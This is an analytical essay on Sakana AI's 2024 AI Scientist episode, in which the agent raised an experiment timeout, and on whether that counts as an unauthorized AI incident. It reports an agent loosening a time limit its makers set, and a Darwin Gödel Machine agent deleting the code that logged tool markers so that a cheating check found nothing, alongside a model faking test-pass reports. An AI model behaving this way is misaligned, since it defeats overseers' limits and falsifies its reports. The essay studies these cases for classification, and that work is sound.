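# The Sakana AI Scientist's time-limit edit of 2024: what happened, how it was reported, and whether it counts as an AI incident

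## What The AI Scientist was and what its makers reported

The AI Scientist was a new program for automating research, made by the Tokyo company Sakana AI. It used a language model to write and run experiments, and the researchers had set a limit on how long each experiment could run. In August 2024 the company reported that when some experiments went over the limit, the program edited code in a way that would have lengthened the limit, instead of trying to make the experiments faster.

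The event is harder to classify than it looks. The program edited code on a real machine while doing work its makers wanted done. Nothing left the makers' control, though. They found the edits, published examples of them, and reported no effect on any computer outside the project. There is reason to count the event as a case of an AI system getting round a limit, but less reason to count it as a case of harm.

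The difficulty becomes practical when someone has to answer Yes or No, as with a forecasting question. Forecasters give the probability that some event will happen by a given date, and a resolver, the person or body that judges the outcome, later applies written rules called resolution criteria to decide between Yes and No. For example, a question might be whether an AI system will take an unauthorized action outside a test before the end of some year. To count the timeout edit, the resolver would need to know whether the researchers had ruled out changes to the limit, and whether the run was itself an evaluation, meaning a trial set up to measure what an AI system can or will do. A question on whether an AI system will edit code to get round a time limit would depend on different facts.

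### How the system worked

On its own, a language model only returns text. It becomes an agent, a system that acts over many steps, when a surrounding program, called a harness, gives it instructions, carries out what it writes and shows it the results. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the AI company Anthropic, distinguishes an agent harness, the software that lets a model act, from an evaluation harness, the software that runs tests and grades the results. The AI Scientist had an agent harness, which also graded the papers the system wrote as its final step.

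A user had to supply a template for every run, which *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) described as starting code that reproduces a small, well-known experiment. One template trained a tiny language model on the works of Shakespeare, which took a few minutes. Each template held an experiment script (experiment.py), a plotting script, a skeleton for the finished paper, and one or two example ideas. The announcement had led some readers to expect less preparation. Beel, Kan and Baumgart, who reported the first hands-on test by outsiders in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research* (2025), had assumed that a written prompt would be enough, but they spent about 15 hours building a template.

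The language model used the template to propose research ideas one after another. For each idea, it wrote an experiment plan and rated the idea's interest, novelty and feasibility. It could then search Semantic Scholar, an online index of scientific papers, and drop any idea too close to published work.

The timeout edit happened in the next stage, the experiments. The model changed the experiment script through Aider, an open-source coding assistant that turns a model's output into edits to files. The harness ran the changed script, returned the results to Aider, and prompted it to take notes in the style of a laboratory journal and prepare the next experiment, up to five for each idea. Each run had a timeout, a rule that stops a program after a set time. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), the account of the system published in *Nature*, gives the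 limit as 7,200 seconds, or two hours, per experiment. If a script crashed or ran out of time, the harness passed the error back to Aider as a fault to fix in the code and tried again, up to four times.

After the experiments, Aider filled in the paper section by section from the notes and plots, with instructions to use only real results. The model searched the literature for references in up to 20 rounds and went over the draft once more to cut repetition. When the document failed to compile, the harness sent Aider the errors to correct.

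A separate agent, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, then reviewed the paper under the guidelines that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, gives its human reviewers. It scored the paper and recommended accepting or rejecting it. Lu and colleagues tested this reviewer on 500 papers submitted in 2022 to ICLR, another leading conference. Its recommendations matched the conference's decisions 70% of the time, compared with 73% for human reviewers in an earlier consistency experiment at NeurIPS.

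The system was designed to feed the reviews into the next round of ideas. For the reported runs, the makers skipped that loop and generated the ideas in advance so they could work on many at once.

### How much of it ran

The scale of the experiments matters for judging how rare the timeout edit was. Lu and colleagues ran the system in three research areas: diffusion modeling (the technique behind many image generators, here applied to toy two-dimensional data), language modeling, and grokking, in which a neural network starts to get new examples right long after it has mastered its training examples. In each area they tried four language models, and the system worked through 51 or 52 ideas with each model.

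| Language model | Diffusion: papers finished | Language modeling: papers finished | Grokking: papers finished | Cost per area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 38 of 51 | 20 of 52 | 25 of 51 | about $250 |
| GPT-4o | 16 of 51 | 16 of 52 | 13 of 51 | about $300 |
| DeepSeek Coder | 31 of 51 | 23 of 52 | 36 of 51 | about $10 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 21 of 51 | 21 of 52 | 30 of 51 | about $120 |

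That adds up to 616 ideas and 290 finished papers. With up to five experiments per idea, the system could have run about 3,000 experiments, not counting repeat attempts. A batch of about 50 ideas took around 12 hours on eight Nvidia H100s, which were high-end AI chips at the time. The makers estimated the cost at $10 to $15 per paper, and the abstract of their own paper gives it as "less than $15 per paper".

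The system's papers were mostly weak. The automated reviewer gave them mean scores of 2.00 to 4.05, depending on the model and the area, while papers accepted at NeurIPS get about 6 from human reviewers. Lu and colleagues advised readers to treat the results as hints for follow-up rather than take them at face value. In one paper they examined closely, the system described a worse result as a "3.3% improvement" and named the wrong hardware, though it had no way of knowing which hardware was used.

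### What became of it

Outside testers found the first version fragile, and Sakana AI replaced it twice. When Beel and colleagues gave it a small project on recommender systems, using GPT-4o, five of the twelve experiments failed on coding errors, and four of the seven finished papers contained wrong or invented numbers. Each paper took only about $6 in model fees and 3.5 hours of human work, however. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) presented a second version, which wrote its own starting code and explored many variants of an experiment in parallel. They sent three of its papers to an ICLR workshop with the organizers' consent. One scored an average of 6.33, enough for acceptance at a workshop that took 70% of submissions, and they withdrew it, as agreed beforehand. *Nature* published the account of both versions in March 2026, after what Sakana AI called a "1.5-year process". In October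 2026, *The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti and colleagues, 2026) introduced a successor that hands the work to several coding agents at once and runs their experiments in sandboxes, which are isolated environments that stop a program from affecting anything outside them. Whether the 2024 runs had a sandbox is disputed.

### The two accounts of August 2024

Sakana AI disclosed the timeout edit in a post on its website and in the accompanying research paper. The post was lighter in tone than the paper, with the episode under the heading "The AI Scientist Bloopers". In it, the company wrote that the system "occasionally tries to increase its chance of success" and gave two examples. In one run, the system edited the code so that the script launched itself repeatedly without end. This self-relaunch is a separate event from the timeout edit, though retellings can easily confuse the two.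 In the other example, the experiments had hit the timeout, and the system "simply tried to modify its own code to extend the timeout period". The company included samples of the changed code, added that sandboxing could mitigate such problems, and referred readers to the paper.

In the paper, Lu and colleagues dealt with the matter among the system's limitations, in a passage headed "Safe Code Execution". They began by admitting that the program had "minimal direct sandboxing in the code", and they listed four things that had gone wrong as a result:

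- In the self-relaunch, the number of running processes grew until a person had to step in.
- In another run the system saved a copy of its work at every training step and filled nearly a terabyte of storage.
- In "some cases" experiments exceeded the time limits, and the system "attempted to edit the code to extend the time limit arbitrarily" where it could have shortened the running time.
- Now and then it brought in software libraries that the researchers did not recognize.

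The makers wrote that the unfamiliar libraries made their safety concerns worse, but commented at more length on the time limit. They called the system's response to the limit creative, and added that "bypassing the experimenter's imposed constraints has potential implications for AI safety". They recommended running the program in a strict sandbox, with limits on internet access and storage.

They also reported that the lack of guardrails had helped them. They had forgotten to create the results folder in the grokking template, and in every run that ended in a paper, the system had caught the mistake and fixed it. Editing code was the system's job, but earlier in the paper, when describing the experiment stage, they had warned that its ability "to arbitrarily edit the code" sometimes had unexpected outcomes.

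The two accounts agree on the core of the event but differ in wording that later readers have relied on. Sakana AI wrote of the system's "own code" in the post, while Lu and colleagues wrote of "the code" in the paper. "Its own code" could mean the experiment script, which the system was meant to rewrite, or the program that ran the system, which would be a much stranger thing for it to change. The post describes one case and the paper describes several. The paper is clear that the system lacked a sandbox, but later papers conflict on this point. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026) repeated the phrase about minimal sandboxing in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, the preprint edition of the *Nature* article. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), two of whom had also worked on the 2024 paper, described a controlled sandbox in *AI Finds A Way*.

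The system did change the code, since the company showed samples of modifications that it "made". The verbs "tried" in the post and "attempted" in the paper fit the purpose of the change, which was to get more time, better than the change itself. The makers did not state in either account whether the system got more time, which of the four models was responsible, or how many runs "some cases" covered. The affected runs might not be among those behind the 616 ideas in the published results, because the makers had also been running the system while they built it.

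The makers did not call the edit unauthorized or describe an escape in either passage. Their strongest phrase, about bypassing a constraint, reflects a judgment that the time limit was a constraint on the system and not just another setting in the code it had been asked to repair.

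## Reconstructing the edit from the primary record

The developers judged that the system had got around a limit they imposed, but their paper has only two sentences on how it did so. Readers can work out more from the prompts, harness settings, code, and screenshots of the edits that the developers also published. These sources agree on the broad sequence of events but not on where in the program the time limit was, and whether the edit could have worked depends on that.

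### From the time limit to the edit

Every experiment began with a prompt that Lu and colleagues reprinted in an appendix. It gave the model the title and plan of the idea, the results of the unmodified experiment as a baseline, and a maximum number of runs. The model had to list the runs it wanted and change the code for the first one. "After you complete each change, we will run the command", the prompt continued, followed by the exact command that starts the experiment script and names its output folder. The prompt did not mention that each run also had a time limit.

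An experiment could easily run too long. The grokking template trains a small network on four datasets, three times each with different random starting points, for a total of twelve short training runs. One of the system's ideas in this area was to compare networks at every combination of four depths and four widths. Putting the whole comparison into one script, with the same datasets and repeats, would have meant training 192 networks instead of the baseline's twelve. Nobody has said that this idea led to the timeout edit, but it shows how an ordinary research plan could run past two hours.

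When an experiment ran past 7,200 seconds, the harness reported the timeout to the model as a fault in the code that needed repair, as if the script had crashed. Lu and colleagues write in their 2026 *Nature* account that Aider received the failing code with the error message and wrote a patch, and the harness then ran the patched script with a new 7,200-second limit.

The screenshot in Sakana AI's post includes the line "Run 2 timed out after 7200 seconds". The model responded, "To address the timeout issue, we need to modify experiment.py", and proposed to "Increase the timeout limit or add a mechanism to handle timeouts". It then raised the limit in the file. Dharna and colleagues, who reprinted the screenshot in 2026, write in their caption that the limit went from two hours to four.

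That is tamer than the wording of 2024, when Lu and colleagues wrote that the system tried to extend the limit "arbitrarily". The one example on show is a doubling. (The caption of 2026 also has the system "doubling down" on the change, in effect. This could be a pun on the two hours becoming four, or it could mean that the model had already tried to raise the limit once.)

The model's stated reason is short and should not carry too much weight. A language model generates its explanation as text, just as it generates the edit, and the explanation may leave out whatever led to the edit. Dharna and colleagues themselves call it an open question whether anyone can trust the reasoning that models write out. Still, the wording has some value as evidence. The model described the timeout, rather than the slow experiment, as the problem, and it announced the change plainly in a reply that the makers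 could read.

### Which timer the model changed

In the released code, the time limit is set in a harness file, separate from the experiment script. A commenter on an online forum compared both files with the screenshots and found that the model was editing the experiment script, as its makers had asked it to, and not the harness. As far as the commenter could tell, the model cannot change the harness in the released program.

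The limit in the screenshot, however, works differently from the one in the released harness. It is code inside the experiment script that compares the current time with a start time stored as "og_t0". The released templates also contain "og_t0", but they use it only to time runs, not to stop them. The commenter therefore thought that the screenshot came from an earlier version of the code, in which the timer was part of the experiment script.

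A second reason to think so is that Lu and colleagues released the runs and data behind their paper, and the commenter could not match the screenshots to anything in the experiment logs. The commenter asked for clarification on GitHub, where the code is hosted, but the question seems to have gone unanswered in the places one would look. The README, the guide to the code, covers missing files, costs and failed documents but does not mention the screenshots. Dharna and colleagues reprinted them two years later without saying which run or version of the code they came from.

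Whether the edit could have had any effect depends on where the time limit was enforced. If the only limit was in the experiment script, the edit would have worked, because Aider saved the file and the harness started it again, so the run could have gone on for four hours. If the harness also had its own limit, as it does in the released version, it would have stopped the run after two hours regardless of the script's limit, and the model would have got the same error back.

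The line about run 2 weakly suggests that the limit was in the harness, because the harness numbers the runs. But the script also receives its run number, in the name of the output folder, so it could have printed the message itself. The *Nature* account describes a limit of 7,200 seconds on every rerun, which also suggests the harness, but it covers the finished system and not necessarily the version in the screenshot.

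A stranger possibility is that the model had written the timer itself. By the time of a second run, Aider had already changed the experiment script at least once, so a given line may not have come from the makers' template. If the model had written the timer, it would have doubled its own limit, and the event would be much less interesting. But Lu and colleagues wrote of "our imposed time limits", which is evidence against this because they had seen the whole run, and nobody outside the project has.

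The commenter also looked for any instruction that treated the time limit differently from the rest of the code, and found none in the released prompts or code comments. This agrees with the prompt in the paper's appendix. The search could still have missed one. Aider adds its own instructions to whatever the harness sends, and the commenter was not sure of having found all of them. Also, if the timer was once part of the experiment script, a note such as "do not change" could have appeared next to it in a file that the makers never released, so whether the edit broke a rule depends partly on what that file contained.

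### Two explanations of the edit

Lu and colleagues, who made the system, called the edit creative and described it as bypassing a constraint. By 2026 the makers used stronger language. They told Dharna and colleagues that the system "occasionally tried sneaky ways to run code for longer", and wondered what "a more Machiavellian and devious agent" might try in the future.

The programmer Jimmy Koppel gave the simpler explanation that when a tool shows a model an error and asks for a fix, the model will remove the error. The timeout appeared as an error, and raising the limit is one way to remove it. On this view, the model need not have treated the limit as a barrier or thought about the limit's purpose.

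Koppel's explanation fits the order of events very well. The harness presented the timeout as a fault in the code, the model described it that way, and the prompt gave it no reason to think otherwise. The same loop also led the system to create a results folder that its makers had forgotten, a fix they were pleased with. In both cases the model received an error and changed the experiment script to prevent it from recurring. People later classed the folder fix as a benefit and the time-limit edit as a safety concern.

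The explanation doesn't settle why the model raised the limit instead of making the experiment faster, which would also have removed the error. Its makers complained that it did not try to do so. One possible answer is that models tend to make small edits, and raising a number is a very small edit. The test by Beel and colleagues offers some support for this. Their template had 6,260 characters of code. Aider added 529 characters on average in the first round of experiments, then 118, 83, 66 and 21 in the following rounds. When an idea failed, the system had often cycled through flawed versions of the same code.

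These figures come from a different project, though, and cover successive experiments rather than repairs after a timeout. They also do not quite answer the complaint, because the model could have shortened the run by changing one number too, for example by halving the number of training steps.

There may have been a good reason not to cut the number of training steps. Fewer steps would have made the new results hard to compare with the baseline in the model's prompt. In grokking, a shorter run might also never reach the interesting change, which comes late in training. Of the quick fixes available, only a longer limit left the experiment as planned. It is impossible to tell from one screenshot whether any of this played a part, and the model's stated reason does not mention it. A researcher whose job ran out of time on a shared computer would quite likely ask for more time before redesigning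 the study, whereas the model edited the limit without asking.

"Sneaky" fits the record less well than "creative". A sneaky edit would involve concealment, and there is no sign of any. The model gave its reason in its reply, and Lu and colleagues stored a copy of every file when the system ran it, including the one the model changed. The makers told Dharna and colleagues that such attempts were "easy to spot and patch".

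The system's behavior elsewhere gives the makers' view some support. Lu and colleagues warned that in language modeling a few of the ideas "effectively cheat". The models were learning to predict the next piece of a text, but information about later pieces leaked into the predictions, so the scores improved for the wrong reason. Someone who already suspects that the system pursues the appearance of success will see the timeout edit as another case. But an ordinary programming mistake would produce the same leak, and Lu and colleagues reported no text in which the model planned it.

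Koppel's explanation concerns the cause of the edit, while "bypassing the constraint" mostly describes its effect, so both could be true. Another participant in the forum discussion compared the model to a junior engineer who raises a timeout to get a failing test to pass, usually from misunderstanding the job rather than deceit. The participant added that the motive may not matter much, since in either case a program removes a barrier that people had put there.

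The explanations do conflict in what they predict about other runs. If the repair loop was the whole cause, a sentence in the prompt such as "each run must finish within two hours, and you may not change this" should have ended nearly all such edits. If the system was inclined to get around limits, some of the edits should have continued. The makers did not report such a test. Without one, Koppel's explanation is better supported, because every part of it is visible in the published record, while the makers' explanation depends on the model having a disposition that a single edit cannot establish.

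### The self-relaunch and the checkpoint run

In the self-relaunch, the model added a line to the experiment script that made the operating system run the script again. The model wrote that this would "ensure the next experiment is automatically started after the current one completes". Each new copy reached the same line and started another. The instruction the model used normally makes a program wait for whatever it has started to finish, so the earlier copies could not close, and the number of running processes kept growing. The time limit may not have helped, because on Linux, which the code was written for, stopping a program does not by itself stop the programs it started.

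The makers have described how the episode ended in two ways. In the 2024 paper, Lu and colleagues wrote that the growth in processes eventually made "manual intervention" necessary. In the 2026 account, the makers told Dharna and colleagues that the script ended up "endlessly calling itself and crashing". Both could have happened, one after the other. The 2024 account is more reliable because it is more specific and closer to the event.

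The prompt's wording is a fairly convincing explanation for the model's mistake. After the sentence about running the command, it continues, "YOUR PROPOSED CHANGE MUST USE THIS COMMAND FORMAT". The makers meant that the edited script must still work when the harness starts it with that command. But a reader who does not know about the harness could easily think the edit itself should contain the command. The forum commenter who analyzed the code proposed this reading, and it closely matches the model's explanation. The model described a way to start the next experiment, which the harness was going to start anyway.

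The self-relaunch is a poor example of a system trying to get more computing power, although it is often grouped with the time-limit edit as if both were part of one such effort. The blog post *Danger, AI Scientist, Danger*, for example, describes a system that tried to "get around resource restrictions and launch new instances of itself". There is no report of a limit on the number of processes that the self-relaunch could have got around. The extra copies were of the experiment script, not the language model, and they brought the work no closer to a finished paper. The self-relaunch also doesn't fit well with Sakana AI's description of it as an example of the system trying to "increase its chance of success".

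The checkpoint run fits even less well. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a network partway through training. Researchers usually save one occasionally, to resume an interrupted run or study how the network changes. In the run that filled nearly a terabyte, the model had the script save one at every step. The makers published neither a screenshot of this edit nor a stated reason for it. Some of the system's ideas did call for saved intermediate states, such as a plan to store a network's attention weights, the numbers that govern which parts of the input it uses, at several points in training. An edit that carried out such a plan without limiting disk use would have this result. The makers recommended a storage limit but did not mention one in the setup, so the system did not bypass anything when it filled the disk.

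The self-relaunch and the checkpoint run make carelessness a more likely common factor than a drive for resources. In both, the model didn't know something about its surroundings that a human researcher would have known, such as what the harness did or how much space there was. Of the three changes, only the timeout edit loosened a limit that people had set on purpose.

### The missing details

Someone who has to judge the event would want several facts that the makers have not published:

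- **The model.** The makers did not name it. If the screenshot predates the published runs, it could even be a model that the paper does not cover.
- **The run.** The idea, the research area, the date and the version of the code are all unknown.
- **The frequency.** The makers gave no number.
- **The effect.** No published log follows the edit to its end, so nobody outside the project can tell whether an experiment ever ran for longer than two hours because of it.

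The missing frequency is the most awkward of these for forecasters, who want to know how often a system of this kind tries to loosen its limits. Calculating that rate requires the number of times the system edited the limit and the number of times it had reason to. The only information on the first is the phrase "some cases". The second is most naturally the number of runs that reached the time limit, because the model had no reason to change the limit otherwise.

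The published results do not give this second number, but they come close. In Lu and colleagues' tables, 515 of the 616 ideas passed the system's own novelty check and 317 got through the experiments, so 198 failed in between. The tables do not separate timeouts from crashes or from Aider's failures to write the code, and an idea that hit the limit once and then recovered would be counted as a success.

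A batch of ideas took 12 hours on eight chips, or 96 chip-hours, which is just under two hours per idea. A single run that reached the two-hour limit would therefore have used more than an average idea's share. If each chip ran one experiment at a time, at most 48 runs per batch could have timed out, and only if the chips did nothing else. The system finished 290 papers in those batches, so the real number must have been well below 48. This gives an upper bound on the timeouts that could have prompted an edit, but not the rate of edits, because the number of edits is unknown.

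A reader could go through the released logs, find the runs that timed out, and count how often the model responded by raising a limit. That rate would be useful, but it would apply to the released version, in which the harness enforces its own time limit and raising a number in the experiment script does not change it. The count would also leave out the edit in the widely seen screenshot, because the screenshot does not match any of those logs.

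## Whose code was edited, and what "self-modifying" can mean

Sakana AI described the edit to experiment.py as a change to the system's "own code". In the same post, the company twice described the system as "modifying and launching its own execution script!" The technology news site Slashdot repeated the claim about "its own code".

Whether "self-modifying" is accurate depends on what counts as part of the system. The AI Scientist had at least four parts that someone could call its own code, and editing one would mean something very different from editing another.

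### Four things "its own code" could mean

Nothing in The AI Scientist changed the language model's weights, the learned numbers that determine what it writes. Weights aren't code in the ordinary sense, but readers can easily take talk of an AI rewriting itself to mean that its weights changed. New weights would change the model's behavior in every later task, whatever program surrounded it. The system did train neural networks, which may cause some confusion, but those were the tiny networks it was studying.

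The agent software turns the model's text into actions. It includes the prompts, the tools the model can use, any stored memory, and the logic that decides what happens next. In The AI Scientist this was mostly Aider and the makers' prompts. If the model had rewritten how Aider edits files, the change would have affected the work on every later idea.

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a pair, (θ, Σ), where θ is the weights and Σ, the scaffold, is everything built around them, including prompts, tools and safety limits. The timeout edit is easier to judge if the limits are treated separately, as part of the harness that runs the experiments. A change to the harness could lift a limit for every later experiment, including those on ideas the model had not yet proposed.

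The system was working on the experiment script. A change to the script affects that experiment and later ones on the same idea, because each new experiment starts from the previous one's script. The change probably did not carry over to the next idea. The best evidence is that the grokking template lacked a results folder, and the system fixed this again in run after run. If it had saved the fix to the shared template, most runs would never have hit the error.

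### Where the two edits belong

Both edits changed the experiment script. The model's reply places the timeout edit there, and Lu and colleagues wrote that the system put the self-relaunch code "in the experiment file".

The full sentence in Sakana AI's post fits this too. It says that instead of "making its code run faster," the system "simply tried to modify its own code". The code that ran too slowly was the experiment, so "its own code" most naturally means the experiment as well. Two years later, Dharna and colleagues still wrote "its own execution script", while explaining that the makers had given the system the ability to modify experiment code.

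Some of the confusion comes from the word "itself". In the self-relaunch, the script launched itself but did not modify itself, because the model wrote the new line. In the timeout edit, the model modified a script, not itself. Calling both the model and the script "the AI" makes it sound as if an AI modified and launched itself, which happened in neither case.

### The case for calling it self-modification

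The best argument for the label "self-modifying" is that the makers used the time limit to restrain the system, whichever file it was in, and a higher limit would have given the system more time. Code that controls how long a system may work seems to belong to the system in a way that a plotting routine does not. If the timer was in the experiment script, as the screenshot suggests, the script contained both the experiment and a small piece of what would normally be the harness.

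Researchers have used the label for something similar. *MISR* (2024), which tests whether AI agents can reason about themselves, has a group of tasks called "self modification". In one, a job takes a very long simulated time, and the agent can only finish in time by editing a configuration file to speed up its own queries. The file holds only settings, and the agent's weights stay the same.

The makers' wording also counts for something, since they had every reason to know which file they meant.

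The script could also be called the model's own code because the model wrote part of it. The size of that part varied. In the outside test described in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist*, the model wrote on average roughly a ninth of the finished script, and people wrote the rest. More ambitious ideas would have needed more new code, but "its own" is a generous description of a file that someone else started.

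### The case against

Programmers already used "self-modifying code" in a narrower sense, to mean a program that changes its own instructions while it runs. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a book on AI agents, describes it as an old alternative to conditional branches, where a program checks something to decide what to do next. For example, a program that has to open a file on its first pass through a loop could then overwrite an earlier instruction with a jump past that step, so it would never need to check again. Programmers have also used the technique to make programs faster.

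The timeout edit does not fit this meaning, because the run had already timed out and a different program, Aider, changed the file before the harness restarted it. The self-relaunch doesn't fit either, since each copy of the script ran the same instructions as the one before.

The label "self-modifying" can still fit if The AI Scientist as a whole counts as one running program that includes the experiment script, since that program did change some of its own instructions. But on that reading the system modified itself in normal operation, because Aider edited the script for each new experiment. The published batches alone could contain up to about 3,000 cases of self-modification, nearly all of them routine.

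The comparison with *MISR* is also weaker than it looks. The configuration file in *MISR* controls how fast the agent's own model answers, so editing it changes how the agent works. The two-hour limit applied to the experiment, and the language model was idle while the experiment ran. A longer limit would have given the system more computing time, which matters, but would not have changed its prompts, tools or number of repair attempts.

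Ren and colleagues distinguish skills that act on the task or the world from skills that act on the agent's own configuration, for example by writing a new tool or reworking a prompt. They define self-improvement as requiring a lasting change to the configuration, although a later step may undo it. Working notes and other temporary state do not count. An edit to an experiment script acts on the task, and this one probably disappeared when work on the idea ended. Their definition does not settle what counts as self-modification, since a system might modify itself briefly or make itself worse. Even so, saying that the system edited itself is misleading, though it did edit a limit on its own work.

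### A system that does rewrite its agent software

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Sakana AI and the University of British Columbia, shows what the stronger claim would look like. It defines an agent's "own code" as the design of its components, such as its tools, prompts and workflow. Three of the paper's five authors had also worked on The AI Scientist, so within a year they had used the phrase in two quite different senses.

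The name comes from the Gödel machine, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber for a program that rewrites any part of itself once it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are impractical for real AI systems. Zhang and colleagues replaced the proof with a test of whether the changed agent is better at coding.

The process starts with an archive containing one simple coding agent, which can run commands and edit files. In each round, the program picks a parent from the archive. Another model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the record of a task it failed, and proposes one general improvement. The parent then makes that change to its own code, producing a new agent. The program tests the new agent on 10 coding tasks, and on more if it does well. The new agent joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent, because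 a later descendant may perform well.

An agent's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to s × h, where s = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) rises with its score α, and h = 1/(1 + n) falls with its number of working offspring n. An agent with no offspring that solves half its tasks gets a weight of 0.5, while one that solves a fifth of them gets about 0.05, so weak agents always have a small chance of being chosen.

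After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from software projects, up from 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost around $22,000. The agents made changes that a human developer might make. The first agent could only view or overwrite whole files, but later ones could work on particular lines or passages. Some also tried several solutions and had a model choose the best.

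A control run gives some idea of how much the self-modification mattered. When the original agent made all the edits, so that improvements never fed back into the editing, the best score on SWE-bench was 39.0%. Going by these two runs, 19 points of the 30-point gain came from searching for better agents, and the other 11 from having the improved agents do the editing.

Zhang and colleagues never changed the model's weights. When they put a different model into the finished agent, much of the improvement remained. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks and the best evolved agent 59.5%. The gains were in the software around the model, and they lasted beyond the run that produced them. Damage to that software could last too. Only 51.3% of the agents generated in the SWE-bench run had basic code-editing ability, so nearly half of the attempts at self-improvement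 produced an agent that could not do its job. A bad edit to The AI Scientist's experiment script could ruin an experiment or overload a computer, but the agent software would work just as well on the next idea.

### Cheating on its own checks

The clearest problem arose when Zhang and colleagues gave the loop another goal. With very long inputs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as plain text without using the tool. In one example, it invented a report that six tests had passed. To catch this, the researchers had the agent's code add markers to the log whenever the agent really used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call.

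Zhang and colleagues ran 150 rounds and scored each agent from 0 to 2. One agent reached 1.67 without cheating. Another got a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications, but it had removed the code that logged the markers, despite instructions not to change them. This left the check with nothing to find but did not fix the problem. The researchers had hidden the checking functions from the agents, and they reported that this kind of cheating was more common when the functions were visible. In its announcement, *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, Sakana AI said it caught the edit quickly because the archive recorded every change.

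The popular description of the timeout edit fits this case much better than it fits the edit itself, because the agent changed software that it ran on, the change defeated a check on its behavior, and any descendant would have inherited it. If the 2024 timer was in the experiment script, the two cases are alike in that people had put a control inside a file that the agent was free to edit.

Later designers have dealt with this in different ways. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a research agent that can edit its own harness but not the kernel, a protected core that runs and grades the agent. The system rejects any edit that changes a kernel file "by a single byte", and the kernel also enforces a spending limit. Other designers have made more of the system editable. The Darwin Gödel Machine could not change its archive or its rule for choosing parents, but *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*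 (2026) cites newer systems, such as Hyperagents, that can edit even the procedure for making modifications.

### A short test

Someone classifying such a report can identify which file the system edited, who wrote that file and why, and whether the change outlasts the run, meaning all of the system's work on one task. The last row of the table is a hypothetical case for comparison.

| Change | File | Who wrote it, and for what | Does it outlast the run? |
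|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout edit | Experiment script | The makers, as starting code for the system to change; the timer may be the model's | Probably not |
| Self-relaunch | Experiment script | The makers, for the same purpose; the model added the relaunch line | Probably not, though the extra copies kept running for a time |
| Better file editor in the Darwin Gödel Machine | Agent software | The makers, to let the agent do its work | Yes, in the agent's descendants |
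| Deleted markers in the Darwin Gödel Machine | Agent software | The makers, to record real tool use | Yes, in any descendants |
| Raising the limit in The AI Scientist's released harness (imagined) | Harness | The makers, to run and limit experiments | Yes, for all later experiments |

Classic self-modifying code often changes only the copy of a program in the computer's memory, so the change doesn't last, but the code is still called self-modifying. To judge whether a system changed itself, it is therefore better to look at which file was edited and what that file is for. Whether the effect lasts helps show how much the change matters.

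When one file does two jobs, an edit to it should be judged by the lines that changed. We know which file the timeout edit changed, and the system's makers probably wrote the timer. If so, the system changed a limit its makers had set, in a file they had given it to edit.

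## Deciding whether the edit was unauthorized

The makers gave the system the file, which suggests that it was allowed to change anything in it, but they also set the time limit and seem to have wanted to keep it. Whether the edit was unauthorized depends on where the system's permission ended. That boundary could come from an explicit prohibition, the scope of the assigned task, or the purpose of the time limit. These three tests give different answers for the timeout edit.

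### A stated prohibition

On the narrowest test, an action is unauthorized only if someone had ruled it out. The advantage is that a grader can check this against a text. The grading instructions in *When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026), a study of agents that work through a computer's command line, take this approach. The grader lists the stated constraints the agent visibly broke, under the instruction "Do not infer unstated constraints."

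A sentence or two in the instructions can determine whether an action is authorized. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 security-testing tasks in two versions. One version let the agent use any means to reach its target, while the other ruled out certain means, such as changing who owned a customer-support ticket. The goal and the computer environment stayed the same, so the same action could be allowed in one version and a violation in the other.

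By this standard the timeout edit was not unauthorized, because nobody outside the project has found an instruction to leave the limit alone. If the unreleased version of the file contains such an instruction, the edit would be unauthorized.

A timeout is a weaker signal than a locked door, though someone could argue that the limit was itself a prohibition. Programmers routinely raise a timeout when a working program needs longer, and this one was apparently one of many numbers in a script that the model was supposed to change. The commenter who compared the code with the screenshots, in the discussion under *Danger, AI Scientist, Danger*, likened the situation to a game in which players may make any move but may not change the rules, and the model had no indication that the time limit was one of the rules.

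### The scope of the permission

An action can also be unauthorized if it exceeds the system's permissions, even if nobody prohibited it. The AI Scientist's permissions were broad. Lu and colleagues wrote that the system was "free to explore any possible research direction", and the harness prompted it to change the experiment script for each run. This permission covered raising the time limit if the limit was set in that script, but it would not have covered changing the harness.

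Permission to edit a file doesn't settle whether the edit was authorized, however. The same permission covers the missing results folder, the runaway copies and the terabyte of checkpoints, and it would also cover a script that erased the researchers' other work, which nobody would call authorized. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), which classifies the ways agents fail the people who use them, avoids this problem by placing the boundary at what the user "understood they had delegated". It treats failing to follow rules set in advance as a separate kind of failure.

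On that definition, the answer depends on what the makers thought they had let the system decide. They let it choose its experiments, and that choice largely determines the running time. But they also wrote of "our imposed time limits", and their harness treated a run over the limit as a failure. They most likely thought the system could decide how to use its two hours but not take more. If so, the edit was unauthorized, but for a reason the system may have had no way of knowing.

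### The purpose of the limit

Under the purpose test, an action is unauthorized if it defeats a purpose that the designers had and that the system could have inferred. Without the second condition, designers could make any surprising action a violation after the fact by announcing what they had wanted.

The makers probably had a reason for the time limit. Lu and colleagues wrote that they kept experiments small for efficiency and because their computing power was limited, and a cap on running time serves the same purpose. Zhang and colleagues, three of whom had worked on The AI Scientist, wrote more directly that the strict time limit on the Darwin Gödel Machine's runs in 2025 reduced the risk of exhausting resources. The timeout edit was at least an attempt to extend the running time, which would work against that aim.

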